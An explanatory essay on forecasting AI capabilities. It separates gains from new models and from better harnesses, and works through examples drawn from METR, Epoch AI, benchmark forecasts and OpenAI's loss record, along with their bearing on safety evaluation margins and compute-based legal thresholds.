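Model growth is the capability gained by running new models in an old harness, while system growth is the gain from running an old model in new harnesses. The interaction is the extra gain, beyond the sum of those two, from using new models and new harnesses together.

A scale-only forecast includes model growth and omits the other two parts. It may accidentally include some system growth if developers improved their harnesses while scaling up their models, because both gains then appear in the fitted curve as effects of compute.

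A trend forecast already contains the past average of all three parts. Suppose capability has grown each year by the equivalent of ten times the compute, or one factor of ten. Models contributed 0.7 of this factor, harnesses 0.2 and the interaction 0.1. A forecaster who reads about better harnesses and adds another 0.2 a year has counted them twice, and after three years the forecast is too high by 10^0.6, or a factor of about 4. Only a change of pace belongs in the correction:

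corrected growth = trend growth + (future system growth − past system growth)

The correction is zero if harnesses keep adding 0.2 a year, and negative if they slow to 0.1. A change in the interaction between model strength and harness gains calls for the same kind of correction, but the evidence on whether stronger models gain more or less from a harness is too mixed to supply a standard value.

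### A jump or a faster pace

A new harness can raise capability once, or it can make capability grow faster from then on. Suppose a capability index normally rises 10 points a year. With a one-off gain of 6 points, it is up 16 points after one year and 26 after two. If growth increases to 16 points a year instead, it is up 16 after one year and 32 after two. A forecaster who has only the starting and one-year readings therefore cannot tell a one-off gain from faster growth.

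Recent speed-ups in AI show how much this matters. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, about 15 points a year. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of notes begun in 2024) reports that the index began rising roughly twice as fast around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025.

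METR made a similar estimate for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic instead benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. On that reading, each company doubled its pace once, and the leading models are improving only about twice as fast as before. A forecaster who treats the two events as successive doublings for the whole industry would expect four times the original pace.

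METR's record of time horizons is also a much better guide to the pace of progress than to its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. To detect a one-off gain from a new harness, researchers therefore need to run the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, so that any error in the human times affects both results in the same way.

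### One forecast, worked through

Converting a gain to a date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of progress in training methods: 2.8 times a year (the required compute halves every eight months), about 3 times, and about 4 times, which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying this by Amodei's 4 gives tenfold annual growth in effective compute.

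Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which is three factors of ten. At tenfold growth, it is 36 months away. A new harness worth 4 times the compute covers log₁₀ 4, or 0.6, of those three factors:

time saved = 0.60 ÷ 1 factor of ten a year ≈ 0.60 years ≈ 7.2 months

The table repeats the forecast under other assumptions. Where system growth affects the forecast, it starts at 0.2 factors of ten a year. This figure is illustrative and is included in the tenfold total.

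| Assumption | Months to the milestone | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| No unexpected gain | 36.0 | 0 |
| One-off gain of 4 times | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| Same gain, but the trend already included 0.2 of the 0.6 | 31.2 | 4.8 |
| Gain does not last or does not carry over to the milestone's tasks | 36.0 | 0 |
| Next model absorbs the gain as part of its expected progress | 36.0 | 0 |
| System growth doubles, with no one-off gain | 30.0 | 6.0 |
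| One-off gain, and system growth doubles | 24.0 | 12.0 |

The 7.2 months apply only once. A forecaster who subtracts them again next year because the same harness is still in use counts the same gain twice.

Absorption can happen in two ways, which affect the forecast differently. Developers have long trained models to do what harnesses used to do, so past model growth already includes some absorption. If the next model is exactly as good as the trend predicted and the harness adds nothing to it, the date of the distant milestone does not change. The harness still brings forward any milestone it can reach immediately, such as one that needs only three times the compute and was nearly six months away. But if absorption lifts the next model above its predicted level, the 7.2 months are still saved, and the gain moves from the system term to the model term. The forecaster must then stop adding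 it for the harness, or the forecast will count the gain twice and claim 14.4 months.

A lasting change of pace matters more the further away the milestone is. Doubling system growth saves 6 months on a milestone three years away and 12 months on one six years away, while the one-off gain saves 7.2 months on both. The doubling saves more time than the one-off gain when the milestone is more than about 3.6 years away. It would save nothing if system growth were zero to begin with, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues found roughly zero growth over 35 releases of Qwen Code.

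The growth rate is the least certain number here, and the faster AI is improving anyway, the less calendar time a given harness saves. If better software alone gives a tenfold gain each year, the central guess in the Epoch AI newsletter, and compute grows 2.5 times a year, the harness saves 5.2 months. With software gains of 2 or 50 times a year, the ends of the newsletter's interval, it saves 10.3 or 3.4 months.

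Time horizons offer a check on whether a gain of 4 times is realistic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, 7.2 months of progress multiplies the horizon by about 3.5, so a harness worth 4 times the compute should turn a 4-hour horizon into one of about 14 hours. METR found no significant difference when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses, and a gap that large would probably have been visible. The 7-month figure is therefore more of a high estimate than a typical one for autonomous software work in a competent harness.

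### Two forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the few published forecasts that treat the harness separately. In February 2025, they predicted how well AI agents would score on three benchmarks by January 2026. They fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the benchmark score.

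The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple harness, with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards. The two forecasts started far apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use it.

| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
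|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Date of reaching 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) |

The high forecast was somewhat too optimistic for January, when the best widely reported score was about 81%, which Anthropic had announced for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The low forecast was far too pessimistic. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, had already solved 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in the same minimal harness, 16 months before the low forecast expected 90%. mini-SWE-agent may allow more steps than the 50-message harness did, but that is unlikely to explain a miss this large.

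The main error in the forecasts was the size of the gap between them. The better harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 1.2 in log-odds, and the two predictions for January 2026 imply a gap of 1.7. Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with a command line and 74% in a fuller system, a gap of only 0.3. Newer models could do much of what the elaborate harnesses had done for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a fixed harness bonus to the low forecast would have given a reasonable total for January 2026, but only because underestimating model growth would have offset overestimating the harness's lasting benefit.

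Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and might be too conservative, and the low forecast did prove too conservative. They were also predicting benchmark scores, not finished work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

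The January 2026 forecasts for the other benchmarks were 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the score of a human expert in machine-learning research. Pimpale and colleagues attributed the narrow gap on Cybench to how little work had yet gone into harnesses for it. A small gap between low and high elicitation can therefore mean either that harnesses don't help or that few people have tried to build good ones.

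Before forecasting, they tested six methods on past results for 38 models. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for the best models of each period, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the benchmark.

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Combined benchmark score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

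Release date predicted better than compute when the forecast used an intermediate step, probably because the date also reflects improvements in methods. Without that step, compute predicted slightly better. The test periods were short, some only two months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years out. The tests also used question-answering benchmarks, where the harness matters less.

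### What a pretraining budget can reach

A forecaster can also estimate the best score that developers can get from a given amount of pretraining, instead of the typical score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this using about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each benchmark, they plotted the models' scores after all training against the compute used to pretrain their base models, and fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below. Leaving room for a few models above the curve keeps one extraordinary or faulty result from determining it.

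At 10²⁴ operations, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. To test whether such curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. For four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but in mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve.

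The same contrast appears at a fixed model size. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would soon have been useless for mathematics but would have stayed fairly accurate for knowledge. A forecaster therefore needs a separate correction for each kind of task, because a single average would be too small for mathematics and too large for knowledge.

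These curves belong to the model term of the equation. The movement in mathematics came from better data and training, including reinforcement learning, which changed the models' weights. Zhang and colleagues ran their additional models through the same evaluation procedure as the leaderboard they started from, which kept the harness nearly constant, so the curves don't capture gains from better systems. But if more than 2% of new systems start landing above the line, the forecast is missing some form of progress. Testing the same models again in a newer harness would show whether the harness is the missing part.

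### Do the models stand still?

Interest in better harnesses grew partly because pretraining seemed to have stalled. If models stop improving, nearly all capability gains come from the systems built around them. OpenAI's loss record supported the idea of a stall until the end of 2025, but Cotra and Denain found a roughly sevenfold speed-up beginning in February 2026, which contradicts it.

The forecast depends on whether the faster pace lasts. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that it expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace of 0.022 a year, but less than five months at the new pace of 0.156 a year.

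In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that the drop may be a one-off. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

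The catch-up account implies a third pace. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, so reaching 0.76 by about September 2026 means an average drop of 0.043 a year. That is twice the pace of the flat years but less than a third of the recent pace, and it would put 0.70 about 1.4 years away. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025. This fits gw's account, since it means part of the 2026 drop only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached before.

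The measurement may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. That change could distort the figures for the flat years, but it came too long before the 2026 break to explain the steep ones. More fundamentally, the record covers only 13 models from one company, tested on that company's code.

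Two broader measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, did not show the same break from trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a research note in which METR tries to explain why. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a lower loss would then predict each token better but might gain less from long reasoning. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

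If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster should not multiply model growth by seven just because loss is falling seven times as fast, since an index of measured performance already includes whatever the lower loss contributed to released models. The loss record is still a reason to widen the forecast's range, because training methods may later catch up with the stronger base models. In a forecast based on OpenAI's loss, the catch-up account and a lasting acceleration give dates for reaching 0.70 that are about a year apart, considerably more than the 7-month effect of the invented harness.

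### Forecasting a model that is already released

For a model already in use, model growth is zero by definition. Its capability can still rise through system growth, so safety rules that assess a model once, before release, have to allow for this.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025, it extrapolated the time horizon aggressively over the next six months. It concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk in the scenarios it examined. It could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute.

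A six-month margin easily covers gradual harness improvements. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, harnesses would need two and a half years to add what tenfold annual growth adds in six months. But a single new harness worth 7.2 months of progress would use up the whole margin on release, unless the aggressive extrapolation already assumed faster growth than the trend. A margin measured in months of general progress is therefore poorly suited to sudden jumps. Evaluators could instead base the margin on the largest difference they have seen between a good harness and the best one on similar tasks, and repeat the evaluation when a much better harness appears, even if the model is unchanged.

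Laws often use training compute to define which AI models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A better harness doesn't change either count. If a harness improves a model as much as 4 times the training compute would, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations can do what previously took 10²⁵ and still be below the EU threshold.

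Better training erodes these thresholds faster than harnesses do. By the Epoch AI newsletter's central guess, a fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of 10 every year because of better training, while a harness adds a factor of 4 only once. Most Claude models released in 2026, for example, stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Lowering a threshold only to allow for harnesses would therefore fix the smaller part of the problem. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include a model's autonomy and the tools it has access to.

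Pachocki has proposed a different trigger. AI companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would account for more efficient pretraining, which lowers the loss however little compute it uses. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. Companies would also have an incentive to improve their harnesses, because a company at its loss limit could still improve its products by rebuilding the software around its models. The "other measurements" would therefore have to include tests of complete systems.

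A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it if a new harness makes it dangerous. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so the safety margin has to cover every harness that anyone will build for as long as the model is worth using. Suppose a model is 0.8 orders of magnitude below a dangerous level when its developer releases it. If harnesses add 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, they would close the gap in four years. A one-off fourfold gain would close about 0.6 of the 0.8, leaving about one year.

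People with the weights can also fine-tune them cheaply. The curves from Zhang and colleagues are a better guide to the result than the released model's own score, because they show what the most successful further training has achieved from a similar amount of pretraining. The curves leave out gains from better harnesses, so a forecast needs allowances for both. But adding the two allowances would again risk double counting, since fine-tuning can teach a model the same planning or checking that a harness supplies.

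### What to track

A forecaster can estimate most of these terms by repeating a small set of tests. The repeat tests should use downloaded weights where possible, so that the old model stays unchanged.

| Indicator | What it estimates | When to change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One old model, rerun every six months in the best current harness | System growth | After a single rise, move the level; after several rises faster than the past average, raise the growth rate |
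| Each new model in one old, simple harness | Model growth | If growth differs from the trend over several releases |
| The newest model in both the simple harness and the best one | Interaction and absorption | If the gap closes, stop carrying the old gain forward |
| Share of new models above the 98% curve | Progress missing from a compute-based forecast | If it stays well above 2% |
| Published pretraining loss, next to a broad capability index | Whether base models are accelerating, and whether it shows in use | If the index also bends upwards |

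The first three rows need reruns with nothing changed, for comparison, and new tasks as the old ones become too easy. Once the newest model has nearly completed a benchmark, it can no longer be used to measure that model's gains, even though an older model can still improve on the benchmark.

The loss record will help settle the dispute over 2026. If the catch-up account is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements and spare compute. If loss is still falling by about 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, a one-off catch-up would no longer plausibly explain the decline.

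Forecasters should also watch work that no program can check. An example comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the AI designs useful. If the same models produced useful designs in a new harness, that would be much stronger evidence of a general jump in capability than a few more points on software repair.
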